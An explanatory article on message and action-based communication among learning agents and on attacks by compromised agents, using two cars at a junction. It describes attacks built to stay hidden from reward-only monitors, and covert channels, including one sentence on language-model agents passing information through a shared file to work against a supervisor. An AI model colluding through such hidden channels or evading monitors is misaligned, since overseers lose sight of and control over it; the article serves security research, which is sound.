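# Explicit and implicit communication among learning agents, and why security research concentrates on messages

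## How learning agents affect one another

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by reward in a shared environment. An agent is any program that takes in observations and picks actions, such as the controller of a car, a drone or a set of traffic lights. Agents can influence one another through explicit communication, which is sending messages over a dedicated channel, and through implicit communication, which is the information their ordinary actions convey by changing what others observe. An attacker who takes over one agent can mislead the rest either way, but security researchers have mostly studied messages.

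### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less: with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, called the return. Many methods work through action values, where Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, corrects the estimate after every step:

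Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket compares the old estimate with the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′, and α scales each correction. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest value. An attacker can therefore change a decision without rewriting the policy, by distorting the agent's inputs until a different action has the highest value.

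The problem gets harder with several agents, even when they all receive the same reward and their interests don't conflict. Wittner (2026) lists the main difficulties in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent's teammates are part of its environment, so the environment keeps changing as they learn. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each agent may also observe only a small area around itself, so no agent knows the whole state.

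The usual solution is to train the agents together and run them separately. Training typically takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and even the true state (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. This affects security because all the teammates are honest in ordinary training, so an agent learns what their messages and movements mean when nobody is lying.

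### Two cars at a junction

Suppose two driverless cars approach a junction from different roads, both about to turn into a street where a pedestrian has stepped into the road. Car 1 can see the pedestrian. A parked van blocks car 2's view of the pedestrian, but car 2 can see car 1. Car 1 can radio the word "pedestrian" to car 2, or it can brake, which car 2 will see. The cars share one reward, which is high when both get through quickly and nobody is hurt.

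The most similar published test task is Traffic Junction, which *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) used to study attacks on messages. Each car on a grid can press the gas or the brake, observes only the 3×3 block of squares around it, and may send messages freely to the other cars. The penalty is 10 points for a collision and, for delay, 0.01 points multiplied by the number of steps the car has been on the road. Traffic Junction has no pedestrian, but it has the same structure because a car may need information from outside its own view.

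### The formal model

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents and these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Positions and speeds of both cars; whether a pedestrian is in the street |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Accelerate or brake |
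| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′ | How braking changes a car's speed on a wet or dry road |
| R(s, a) | The one reward the whole team receives | Points lost for delay and, far more, for a collision |
| Ωᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | What the cameras of car i can report |
| O(a, s′, o) | The probability of joint observation o after joint action a has led to state s′ | Car 1's camera shows the pedestrian and car 2's shows car 1 |

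The last part of the definition is a discount factor or a fixed number of steps. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, the world changes according to T, each agent receives its own observation according to O, and the team receives its reward. The team return is the total reward over an episode, and researchers usually measure an attack's damage by how much this return falls.

Since no agent sees the state itself, each keeps a history hᵢ of its own past actions and observations. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history, and the behaviour of the whole team is the product of the separate policies:

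π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × …

In the product, car 2's choice depends only on its own history, h₂. What car 1 has seen can affect that choice only if information about it enters h₂, which can happen through explicit or implicit communication.

The restriction makes planning much harder. Finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, so in practice the computation needed grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, showed that free communication lowers the difficulty to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent with a partial view. If messages are also instant and noiseless, as Amato notes, it is optimal for the agents to share all their observations at every step. Real channels have limited bandwidth and sometimes eavesdroppers, so a team has to learn what is worth sending.

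Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, extended the model to cover this choice. Their version, the Dec-POMDP-Com, adds an alphabet of messages and a cost for sending each one, with a null message that costs nothing. At every step an agent acts, observes the result and then sends a message, which arrives at once. In the notation of Xue and colleagues, with h again for the history, each agent now holds two policies:

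- an action policy, pᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, mᵢⁱⁿ), for what to do;
- a message policy, vᵢ(mᵢᵒᵘᵗ | hᵢ, mᵢⁱⁿ), for what to send.

Both depend on the agent's history and on its incoming messages mᵢⁱⁿ. A communication protocol combines the whole team's outgoing messages into what each member receives. It may delay messages or deliver them only to nearby agents.

The extension is convenient but no more expressive. Amato points out that messages can always be treated as ordinary actions and observations, with their cost subtracted from the reward, which gives a plain Dec-POMDP again. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2020) keeps everything in one model but splits each agent's actions and observations into an environment part and a message part. The split is useful because a message usually arrives as sent, or with noise of a known kind, whereas the effect of an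 action on a shared world is hard to predict.

### Radioing and braking

Explicit communication uses a separate set of message actions. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an early and influential study of learned messages, other agents observe a message, but it has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) uses nearly the same definition, based on channels independent of the environment's dynamics. When car 1 radios "pedestrian", the message itself doesn't change any car's position or speed. It becomes one of car 2's observations, and any effect on the road depends on what car 2 does next. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk when sending them carries no penalty.

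Implicit communication happens when an agent's actions influence what the others observe. When car 1 brakes, the transition function T turns the braking into a lower speed, and the observation function O turns that speed and the brake lights into what car 2's camera reports. Car 1 brakes to avoid the pedestrian and would have done so on an empty road. It loses a few seconds, and the information car 2 receives is a by-product. An observation can convey more if the agents have agreed beforehand on what it means. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots with a rule to meet at one place if the first sees the second at location A, and at another place otherwise. The second robot's location then determines the meeting place, although neither robot has sent a message.

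These basic definitions work for the junction example. Other definitions, such as those in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021), depend on whether the sender intended to inform anyone, so they classify some cases differently.

An action is usually the more ambiguous signal. Wittner observes that agents must learn to tell a deliberate cue from a state of affairs that arose in the normal course of the task. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say that a pedestrian is present on 5% of approaches, that car 1 always brakes for one, and that it also brakes on 20% of the other approaches, for a cyclist or a pothole. When car 2 sees car 1 brake, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a pedestrian at

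0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.21.

If the radio gives a false warning on only one in a thousand approaches without a pedestrian, the word "pedestrian" raises the probability to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98.

Braking still gives car 2 useful information, since 21% is four times the starting figure and may well justify slowing down. Braking also works as a signal when the radio is broken or the cars have no common protocol. But both calculations assume that car 1 behaves as it did in training. If someone else takes control of car 1, the percentages no longer hold, and car 2 has no direct way of knowing that this has happened.

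### What an attacker knows, controls and wants

A threat model states what the attacker can see, what it can change and what it wants. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) sets out its threat model under the headings of knowledge, capability and objective. Results mean little without a threat model, because a defence that holds against a weak attacker may fail against a stronger one.

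*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the capabilities an attacker may have against a single learning agent: altering the state of the environment, the agent's observation, the action it takes, or the reward it receives. At the junction, the attacker could place a dummy in the street, tamper with a camera, override the brakes, or falsify the score during training. If a team of agents communicates by radio, the attacker may also be able to alter their messages. A compromised agent is one whose messages or actions the attacker controls, and the target agent is the honest agent whose decisions the attacker wants to change. If the attacker controls car 1's radio and wants car 2 to drive on, car 1 is compromised and car 2 is the target.

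Most threat models also limit the attacker, who may control only m of the n agents and may make only small changes, or perturbations. Zhu and colleagues let their attacker add a perturbation δ to a compromised agent's observation only if its size ‖δ‖ is at most ε, so the attacker cannot replace the whole observation. Some attackers can corrupt the training itself, while others can only interfere with agents that have finished learning. Xue and colleagues also assume that the honest agents do not know which teammates are malicious. Engineers use the term "Byzantine agent" for a team member that appears to work but may behave arbitrarily badly.

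NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and model architecture, and may also know the defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the learned parameters.

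Researchers disagree about whether to assume a white-box or a black-box attacker. Xue and colleagues reject the white-box setting as too idealistic for many real situations, while Zhu and colleagues adopt it to test the worst case, which is also the main reason NIST gives for studying it. A successful attack is more alarming in the black-box setting, because the attacker needs less knowledge of the system, and a defence is more reassuring if it withstands a white-box attacker.

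The attacker normally aims to do damage and to avoid detection. Xue and colleagues define the first aim as minimising the team's expected return. For the second, they penalise the attacker according to how far its message is from the one the agent would have sent, and they leave the compromised agent's action policy unchanged.

The two aims can collide. If the team's operators watch the return, an attacker that lowers it a great deal also sets off the alarm. Zhu and colleagues avoid the collision by measuring damage on a different scale. Their attack is effective if it raises a separate safety cost, and stealthy if the reward falls by no more than a tolerated amount:

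J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ η

Here J is the expected return, π the normal joint policy and π̃ the policy under attack. This makes the attack stealthy to a monitor that checks only rewards. A monitor that compared each car's speed with its usual speed might detect the same attack immediately, so calling an attack hidden is incomplete without specifying the observer.

Suppose the compromised car 1 brakes for the pedestrian as it always has but withholds the radio warning. Anyone who checks its driving will find nothing wrong. If the attacker instead uses the car's movements to mislead car 2, an observer can see them. Xue and colleagues studied only messages because, they said, an attacker that works through actions often has to behave so bizarrely that it is easy to detect. But in the invented figures above, an honest car 1 brakes without a pedestrian on almost one approach in five, so an occasional deceptive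 stop would look much like its honest ones.

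## Where the line between messages and actions falls

The claim that attacks through actions are too conspicuous to matter depends on being able to tell actions from messages. Radioing is easy to tell from braking, but a flash of the headlights is harder to classify. Suppose car 1 has no radio and flashes its headlights at car 2. Headlights are meant to light the road, so nobody has given the cars a channel for messages, yet the flash moves neither car and its only purpose is to inform.

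Researchers have sorted such cases by four criteria: whether the signal has its own channel, whether the sender meant to inform anyone, whether the information comes from the sender's physical position, and whether the signal changes the world or reduces the sender's payoff. All four criteria separate the radio from the brake, but they conflict on most of the cases in between.

### A separate channel

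Work on learning agents mostly uses the first criterion. In *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek and Amato (2016) apply it to modelling frameworks. A framework supports explicit communication if it has a separate set of communication actions. Without such a set, agents can still communicate implicitly. In Oliehoek and Amato's example, one agent can mark a blackboard with chalk and the others have sensors that detect the mark, so information can pass between them although the model contains no message actions. Ahilan and Dayan use the same criterion when they divide actions and observations into an environment part and a message part.

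Because the definition describes a framework, an event can change category when somebody rewrites the model. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) also uses a blackboard, but as a shared memory that collects the histories of all agents currently in contact. Writing on the board is implicit communication in the chalk example but part of the communication mechanism in this paper.

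Taking away the channel does not take away implicit communication. Oliehoek and Amato point out that only models with two kinds of independence rule it out. Goldman and Zilberstein define both by splitting the state s into s₁ and s₂, one part for each agent. For agent 1 the conditions are

Pr(s₁′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s₂′) = Pr(s₁′ | s₁, a₁)

Pr(o₁ | s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₂) = Pr(o₁ | s₁, a₁, s₁′)

and agent 2 has to meet the matching pair. Under the upper condition, nothing agent 2 does affects agent 1's part of the world. Under the lower one, nothing agent 2 does affects what agent 1 senses there. It takes very little to break them. If two rovers can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, where each ends up depends on the other. If each carries a flashlight, one rover's light changes what the other can see. Two cars on one road meet neither condition. An engineer can switch off their radios,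 but can't stop car 2 from learning something from car 1's movements unless car 2 stops looking at car 1 altogether.

Agents can also share information without communicating. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots that agree to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't. Each robot can see the sky, so neither has to inform the other. The researchers call the weather a common uncontrollable feature, meaning that neither agent's actions affect its probability. Fog that makes both cars slow down would be another such feature. An attacker who controls one car cannot use the fog to mislead the other, since by definition neither car's actions alter it.

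### The sender's intent

Research on how people and robots work together often uses intent to separate explicit from implicit communication. Breazeal and colleagues, whom *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* quotes, call communication implicit when an agent's behaviour unintentionally reveals information. The flash of the headlights is then explicit, because its purpose is to inform. The paper likewise counts gestures and other communication through actions as explicit but non-verbal. Its examples of this kind from nature include reef fish that shake their bodies at each other and octopuses that punch their collaborators. Wolves communicate implicitly when they shift position according to where the rest of the pack is standing.

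It is hard to say what a trained policy intends. The same paper objects that the definition requires researchers to attribute human-like mental states to artificial agents, and requires the agents to reason about one another's. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking whether the agent would act differently if nobody could see it. Suppose, with invented distances, that a car alone on the road starts braking 20 metres before a pedestrian, while a car trained with a teammate starts at 25 metres because the earlier warning spares car 2 a hard stop. The extra 5 metres serve to inform and the other 20 to stop, so on this reading intent is a matter of degree. A shared reward encourages such mixtures because training adds both benefits into one number.

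The criterion has a worse fault for security. An attacker who makes car 1 brake to mislead car 2 is deliberately conveying information, so the false stop would be explicit communication, while an honest stop that looks the same would be implicit. An attack through implicit communication would then be nearly a contradiction in terms, and Xue and colleagues would have nothing to call conspicuous. Car 2 also couldn't apply the criterion, because it sees the stop but not the reason for it.

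### The sender's position

De Greeff and Nolfi, who studied communication in simulated evolution, avoid the question of intent. *Multi-Agent Curricula* adopts their notion of an implicit signal, which is one that an agent's physical position generates as it interacts with its environment. Teammates simply observe it. The paper's task is a chase with two pursuers and an evader, at positions q₁, q₂ and qₑ. Without messages, pursuer 1 observes

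o₁ = [q₁, q₂, qₑ]

and all it learns from its partner is what it can gather from q₂. With explicit communication the observation has one more entry, m₂, which is whatever the partner chose to send at the previous step. To classify a signal, a researcher only has to check which entry carried it.

By this criterion, a robot that drives to location A because its partner will read the location as a choice of meeting place is signalling implicitly, even though the move is deliberate. The criterion clearly classifies anything that shows up as a position, including a car's braking, since successive positions reveal its speed. But brake lights, a chalk mark and a flash of the headlights fit neither category, because they aren't positions and don't arrive as m₂.

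### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists ask what a signal costs, because they want to know when a receiver should believe it. Goldman and Zilberstein contrast their own model with games in which one player sends a single free message and the other may change its action in response. Such cheap talk is credible only as far as the two players want the same thing. A costly signal can be credible even between players whose interests conflict, as long as it costs a liar more than the lie would gain. If g is the gain from being believed, the signal separates honest senders from liars when

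cost to an honest sender < g < cost to a liar.

A university degree can tell an employer something about an applicant's ability, for instance, if able people find it much easier to earn one.

Members of an honest team share one reward, so cheap talk is enough for them. It isn't enough when one of the agents is compromised. A false stop takes time and sending a false radio message doesn't, but this makes actions the safer signals only if the sender wants to avoid delay. Xue and colleagues' attacker wants the team return to fall, so the delay itself slightly helps it.

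Using cost to separate messages from actions combines two tests that can give different answers: whether the signal changes the state, and whether it changes the reward. A radio message with a fee changes the reward but not the state. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines a message as having no direct effect on the environment or the reward. Read strictly, this definition excludes messages with a fee. In Goldman and Zilberstein's model, the cost of a message may represent bandwidth, the effort of computing what to send, or the risk that a competitor is listening.

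### How a message reaches the world

The mathematics behind the separate channel is short. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, who study attacks on messages, let every agent choose an environmental action and a message at each step. The next state depends only on the current state and the environmental actions. With a for the joint action and σ for the joint message,

Pr(s′ | s, a, σ) = T(s, a, s′)

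and σ does not appear on the right. Messages enter the model through the observations: what agent i observes consists of its own view of the environment followed by the messages it has received. Any effect on the world therefore has to pass through a receiver's decision. For the two cars, with the action policies p₁ and p₂,

Pr(s′ | s, h, mⁱⁿ) = Σₐ T(s, a, s′) × p₁(a₁ | h₁, m₁ⁱⁿ) × p₂(a₂ | h₂, m₂ⁱⁿ)

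where the sum runs over the joint actions. If neither car's choice varies with what it hears, the messages drop out of the formula and the world moves as if the radios were off. Braking can't drop out in this way, because a₁ is inside T. Car 1 slows down whether or not car 2 is watching.

A false message does harm only if an honest agent acts on it, so an agent that ignores its radio is immune, though it also misses true warnings. A hostile action can do harm without deceiving anyone. Car 1 can mislead car 2 by braking, but it can also drive into car 2. A fall in team return after a hostile action may therefore reflect both deception and physical damage, and an experimenter has to separate the two before concluding anything about communication.

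Messages and actions also differ in what a compromised agent can falsify. Oliehoek and Amato stress that the symbols in the message model have no inherent meaning and acquire one only when the best joint policy is solved for. A movement carries some information without any such convention. Goldman and Zilberstein observe that, policies aside, this information is limited to features of the state. A compromised car 1 can radio that it has stopped while it is still rolling, but car 2's camera will show it rolling. If car 1 does brake to a stop, it can mislead car 2 only about the reason.

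### Turning messages into ordinary actions

Amato's remark that a message can always be treated as an ordinary action has a formal proof behind it. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, show that the Dec-POMDP and the Dec-POMDP-Com, the version with messages, are equivalent. One direction takes a line: a Dec-POMDP is a Dec-POMDP-Com with an empty alphabet. For the other direction they split each step in two, so that the agents first act and then send. Let the model with messages have n agents, an alphabet Σ and a charge C(σᵢ) for each message, which is zero for the null message and normally negative for the rest. The plain Dec-POMDP then has these parts:

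1. **States.** Every state gets a flag: S′ = S × {0, 1}. In (s, 0) the agents can only act, and in (s, 1) they can only send.
2. **Actions.** The messages join the ordinary actions: Aᵢ′ = Aᵢ ∪ Σ.
3. **Observations.** Each possible bundle of messages from the n − 1 teammates becomes a new observation: Ωᵢ′ = Ωᵢ ∪ Σⁿ⁻¹.
4. **Transitions.** Acting moves the world as before and sets the flag to 1, so T′((s, 0), a, (s′, 1)) = T(s, a, s′). Sending resets the flag and leaves everything else alone, so T′((s, 1), σ, (s, 0)) = 1. All other transitions have probability zero.
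5. **Observation probabilities.** After acting, the agents observe what they would have observed in the original model. After sending, each one observes its teammates' messages with probability 1.
6. **Rewards.** Acting earns the original reward, and sending earns the sum of the charges, C(σ₁) + … + C(σₙ).

Suppose the two cars at the junction can send two messages, "pedestrian" and the null message, and both cars are rolling with the flag at 0. In the acting half, the cars choose their actions, T determines where they end up, and the flag changes to 1. Car 1's camera now shows the pedestrian, and car 2's shows car 1. In the sending half, car 1 picks "pedestrian" and car 2 picks the null message. Neither car moves, the flag returns to 0, and car 2 observes car 1's message, so it can brake in the next acting half. At each choice, an agent has exactly the information it would have had in the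 original model with messages, so an optimal policy for the plain model is also optimal for the original.

The construction has a cost in size, which Seuken and Zilberstein check with some care. Two cars with two messages need only two new observations each, but ten agents with ten messages each need 10⁹, since the number of bundles, |Σ|ⁿ⁻¹, grows exponentially with the team. That could in principle have pushed the problem into a harder class. It doesn't, because the number of possible message histories is at most

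(|Σ|ⁿ)^|S| = 2^(n · |S| · log₂|Σ|)

which is still a single exponential in the size of the problem. The plain model was NEXP-complete already, so the two stay level. A further proof adds the team model of Pynadath and Tambe, with and without messages, provided that agents remember everything they have observed and received.

Goldman and Zilberstein reach a compatible result by another route, showing that adding direct or indirect communication leaves the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problems they analyse. This is consistent with the finding that free communication lowers the difficulty to PSPACE, because the general model also includes problems in which sending any message loses more reward than it gains, and those are as hard as problems with no messages.

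### What the reduction leaves standing

In the plain model, "pedestrian" is an ordinary action that influences another agent's observation. Oliehoek and Amato's definition therefore classes it as implicit communication, even though the radio is unchanged. The distinction between explicit and implicit communication comes from the model, and drawing it does not let a model express anything more. Seuken and Zilberstein conclude that the choice of model should depend on its purpose. Modelling messages separately suits an analysis that compares types of communication, while the plain model is more compact if messages are treated like any other action.

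Threat models can be translated too. An attacker who controls car 1's message policy but not its action policy becomes one who controls car 1's choices only while the flag is 1. Standen and colleagues study an attacker who alters some of the messages that reach a single agent. In the plain model, this is an attack on that agent's observations, limited to the sending half of each step. A guarantee against every attack on actions or observations would therefore cover attacks on messages as well. However, the equivalence concerns only what an honest team can achieve. Whether an attacker can reach the radio more easily than the brakes, and what a monitor would notice, depend on the equipment and can't be derived from the reduction.

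The plain model still shows part of the difference, even with all the labels removed. From (s, 1), every joint message leads to the same next state, (s, 0). Replacing one message with another changes what the teammates observe and perhaps the charge, but nothing else until somebody reacts. This gives a swap test for any set of actions in any model. If exchanging one action for another changes only what others observe, the choice among them works like a message. Unlike the brakes, the headlights pass this test, as long as the model doesn't track how brightly they light the road.

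### Traces, delays and prices

Ants lay pheromone on the way home from food, and other ants follow the trail. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy in 1959 for a related habit of termites, whose building work stimulates further building. It now covers any coordination through traces left in the environment, and Wittner notes that researchers often compare implicit communication among learning agents with pheromone trails. A trace is part of the state, so it can outlast the sender's presence. In computer versions a simple rule is

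x′ = (1 − ρ) x + d

where x is the amount of pheromone at a spot, d is the new deposit and ρ is the share that evaporates at each step. With ρ = 0.1, about 35% of a deposit remains after ten steps.

The swap test divides stigmergy into actions and messages. A ball of mud that a termite adds to a pillar becomes part of the nest and supports what is built on it, so adding it is an ordinary action with informative side effects. Pheromone affects only the animals that smell it, so it is a message. A programmer who gives software agents a "deposit" action and a sensor for the deposits has in effect built a message channel in which messages fade and don't identify their senders. Real termites combine action and message, because they put pheromone in the mud.

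Delay makes radio messages look more like traces. Oliehoek and Amato describe teams whose messages take k steps to arrive. At step t, every agent knows what all of them had done and seen up to step t − k, and has to reason about the rest. With k = 2, car 2 learns at step 7 what car 1 saw at step 5. To represent delayed messages in a plain Dec-POMDP, a modeller has to store them in the state until they arrive. They are still messages, because they affect only what their receivers will observe.

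The line is harder to draw when sending a message carries a penalty, because it depends on how the modeller represents the penalty. A penalty that is only subtracted from the reward doesn't change the state. But if sending drains the battery that also drives the car's wheels, and the model tracks the charge, then a message changes the state and may limit what the car can do later. Even then, if every word drains the same amount, choosing one word over another makes no difference to the charge.

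Agents' actions can also affect whether they can communicate. Al-Husseini and colleagues observe that earlier models with costly, delayed, noisy or intermittent messages keep the channel separate from the environment, so what the agents do never affects their later ability to communicate. In their own model, each agent has a waiting time until it can next share information, and the distribution of that time can depend on the state and on the agents' actions. When the waiting time reaches zero, the agent pools its memory with the others in contact. Until then, it acts only on what it knows by itself. One of their examples is area-wide jamming, where a vehicle gets its link back by moving out of the jammed area. A compromised agent might therefore cut off its teammates' messages just by moving, without sending or altering any. A threat model that treats messages and actions separately has no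 obvious place for this attack.

In one standard test problem, the agents' ordinary action is sending a message. Seuken and Zilberstein describe two agents that share a broadcast channel with room for one message per step. The team earns 1 point when a message gets through, and nothing when both agents send at once or neither does. Each agent then observes its own queue and receives unreliable signs of whether a collision occurred. An agent that detects a collision has evidence that its partner also had something to send. This is implicit communication, even though the actions that produce it are transmissions.

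### Code words and covert channels

*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* introduces the Implicit Channel Protocol, which turns ordinary actions into a code. The protocol uses what the paper calls scouting actions, which mainly change what agents observe. These actions either have no effect on the state and reward or have the same effect whichever one the agent picks. One example is giving a hint in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A hint about another player's cards uses up one token, whatever the hint is. Another example is scanning part of the map in the video game *StarCraft II*, which uses up energy.

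A scouting action carries two kinds of information. A hint that a player's second card is red gives that player a fact about the card. The choice of this hint over the others can carry a further meaning if the players have agreed on one. In an invented example, "your second card is red" might also mean "play your fourth card". The protocol fixes these meanings in advance with a mapping from messages to scouting actions that all agents share. At each step, an agent either takes a regular action or sends a message. To send a message, it uses the mapping to convert the message into a scouting action, and its teammates reverse the mapping to recover the message. In the simplest version, there is one message for each scouting action, so a choice among eight scouting actions can carry three bits.

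The paper calls this implicit communication, which is correct if explicit communication requires a separate channel, since the game provides no way to send messages, but it is explicit if the criterion is intent. It also passes the swap test, because every hint uses one token and any two hints differ only in what the players learn. The scouting actions have nearly the same structure as messages after Seuken and Zilberstein's reduction, except that they also report on the environment. One version of the training begins with a direct channel and later maps the messages onto actions. A compromised player that picks the wrong code word changes only what an honest hint would also have changed on the table. The fact that braking is an action therefore cannot by itself explain why false braking is conspicuous.

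Computer security has a related concept, the covert channel, which is a route not intended for communication that programs use to pass information against the rules. Suppose an operator forbids two programs on one machine to exchange data. The first can still send a 1 by keeping the processor busy for a second, or a 0 by leaving it idle, while the second reads each bit by timing its own work. Two compromised cars could communicate similarly through the timing of their braking. If a camera can distinguish four braking patterns, each stop carries two bits. Two language-model agents could also pass information through the wording of a shared file.

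This covert channel works the same way as the Implicit Channel Protocol, but the agents use it without permission. It differs from the attack on car 2, an honest receiver that the attacker wants to deceive, because the agents at both ends of a covert channel work together against a supervisor. Banning messages cannot close such a channel as long as the agents can observe each other's choices.

For describing an attacker, the separate channel is the most useful of the four criteria. It corresponds to something the attacker has to break into, such as the radio or the brakes, and nobody has to guess at motives. Its weakness is that it gives an answer only relative to a model, so a claim about "attacks on actions" is incomplete until somebody specifies which actions the model contains and whether some of them work as code words. The criteria classify the cases as follows:

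| Case | Separate channel | Sender's intent | Sender's position | Does the signal itself change the state or reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free radio warning | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | No: cheap talk |
| Radio warning with a fee | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Reward only |
| Delayed radio warning | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | No, apart from the stored message |
| Honest braking for a pedestrian | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Both |
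| False braking to mislead car 2 | Implicit | Explicit | Implicit | Both |
| Standing at location A by agreement | Implicit | Explicit | Implicit | State, and reward if moving has a cost |
| Flash of the headlights | Implicit | Explicit | Neither | No, unless the model tracks the lights |
| Chalk mark on a blackboard | Implicit if chalk is an ordinary action | Explicit | Neither | State, but only the mark |
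| Termite's ball of mud, without pheromone | Implicit | Implicit | Neither | State |
| Software pheromone with its own action and sensor | Explicit | Explicit | Neither | State, but only the trace |
| Scouting action used as a code word | Implicit | Explicit | Neither | No, or equally for every code word |
| Covert channel through a busy processor | Implicit | Explicit | Neither | State: the other program slows down |
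| Weather that both agents observe | No communication | No communication | No communication | No agent sends a signal |

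## How learned messages work and how they are attacked

Most learning agents send lists of numbers rather than words, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. Training adjusts the sender's and receiver's neural networks together until the sender's messages help the receiver act. An attacker therefore only needs to find numbers that change what the receiver does, and can do so without understanding the messages.

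Xue and colleagues tested their attack on three designs. CommNet averages the messages an agent receives, TarMAC weights them by relevance, and NDQ sends only the few likely to change a decision.

### From sender to receiver

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet. A first network turns the observation of agent j into a list of numbers hⱼ, which is both the agent's internal state and its message. Each of the n agents then receives the average of its teammates' lists,

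cⱼ = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ hₖ, summed over all teammates k,

and a second network combines hⱼ and cⱼ into a new hⱼ. After one or more such rounds, a last layer converts hⱼ into a probability for each action. A small change in a message produces a small change in the receiver's output, and calculus gives its size, known as the gradient. When two cars collide, the training algorithm can follow the gradients back through the average and adjust what the other cars send. An attacker with access to the networks can use the same gradients to find the most harmful change to a message.

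In Traffic Junction, the simplest version of CommNet cut the share of episodes with a collision from 20.6% without communication to 2.2%. Even cars that could see nothing around them avoided collisions 90% of the time. Most messages were close to zero, so the cars had learned to send almost nothing unless they had something to report.

An average gives every sender the same weight. TarMAC, which Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, proposed, lets the weights vary. Each message has a signature kᵢ, which describes the agents it is meant for, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content. The receiver computes a query qⱼ from its own history and compares it with every signature:

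wⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ · kₗ / √d)

cⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the length of the signature, and the weights wⱼᵢ add up to 1. The better a signature matches the query, the more its value counts. A TarMAC message goes to every agent, and the sender never names a recipient. The signature might describe cars heading east, for instance, but not car 2 in particular. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still uses TarMAC as an example of targeted communication. On a harder version of Traffic Junction, with four junctions and up to 20 cars, TarMAC succeeded in 97.1% of episodes when the cars exchanged two rounds of messages per step, compared with 78.9% for CommNet and 74.1% for cars without communication.

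NDQ, short for nearly decomposable Q-functions, starts from agents that can mostly act alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, train each sender i to maximise

Σⱼ [ I(Aⱼ; Mᵢⱼ | Tⱼ, M₍₋ᵢ₎ⱼ) − β H(Mᵢⱼ) ]

The first term is the mutual information between the message Mᵢⱼ and the receiver's action Aⱼ. It measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about that action, given the receiver's history Tⱼ and its other incoming messages. The second term is the entropy of the message, which measures how much it varies, and β sets how heavily that variation is penalised. Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so Wang and colleagues optimise a bound that pulls each number in the message towards zero unless it helps to predict the receiver's action. The sender then drops the numbers whose average stays near zero.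 In *StarCraft II*, the team could drop more than 80% of its messages without playing worse.

The numbers that remain in the message are direct inputs to the receiver's action values, Qⱼ(τⱼ, aⱼ, mⱼⁱⁿ), where τⱼ is the receiver's history. Training has selected these numbers for their influence on the receiver's choice, so they are also the most useful ones for an attacker to change.

### How a false message changes a choice

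Suppose that car 2 at the junction hears from three other cars and that each message is a single number, higher for more danger. Car 1 sees the pedestrian clearly and sends 0.9. Car 3 has a partial view and sends 0.3, while car 4 sees nothing and sends 0. Car 2 combines the messages into c and estimates

Q(brake) = 5 and Q(accelerate) = 8 − 10c

so it brakes whenever c is above 0.3. All these figures are invented, and the real CommNet and TarMAC output action probabilities where the example has values, but a false message enters at the same point.

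With averaging, c is 0.4 and car 2 brakes. If the attacker controls car 1 and sends 0.5 instead of 0.9, c falls to 0.27 and accelerating has the higher value. The attacker has to lower the message by more than 0.3, so limiting changes to 0.2 would stop this attack.

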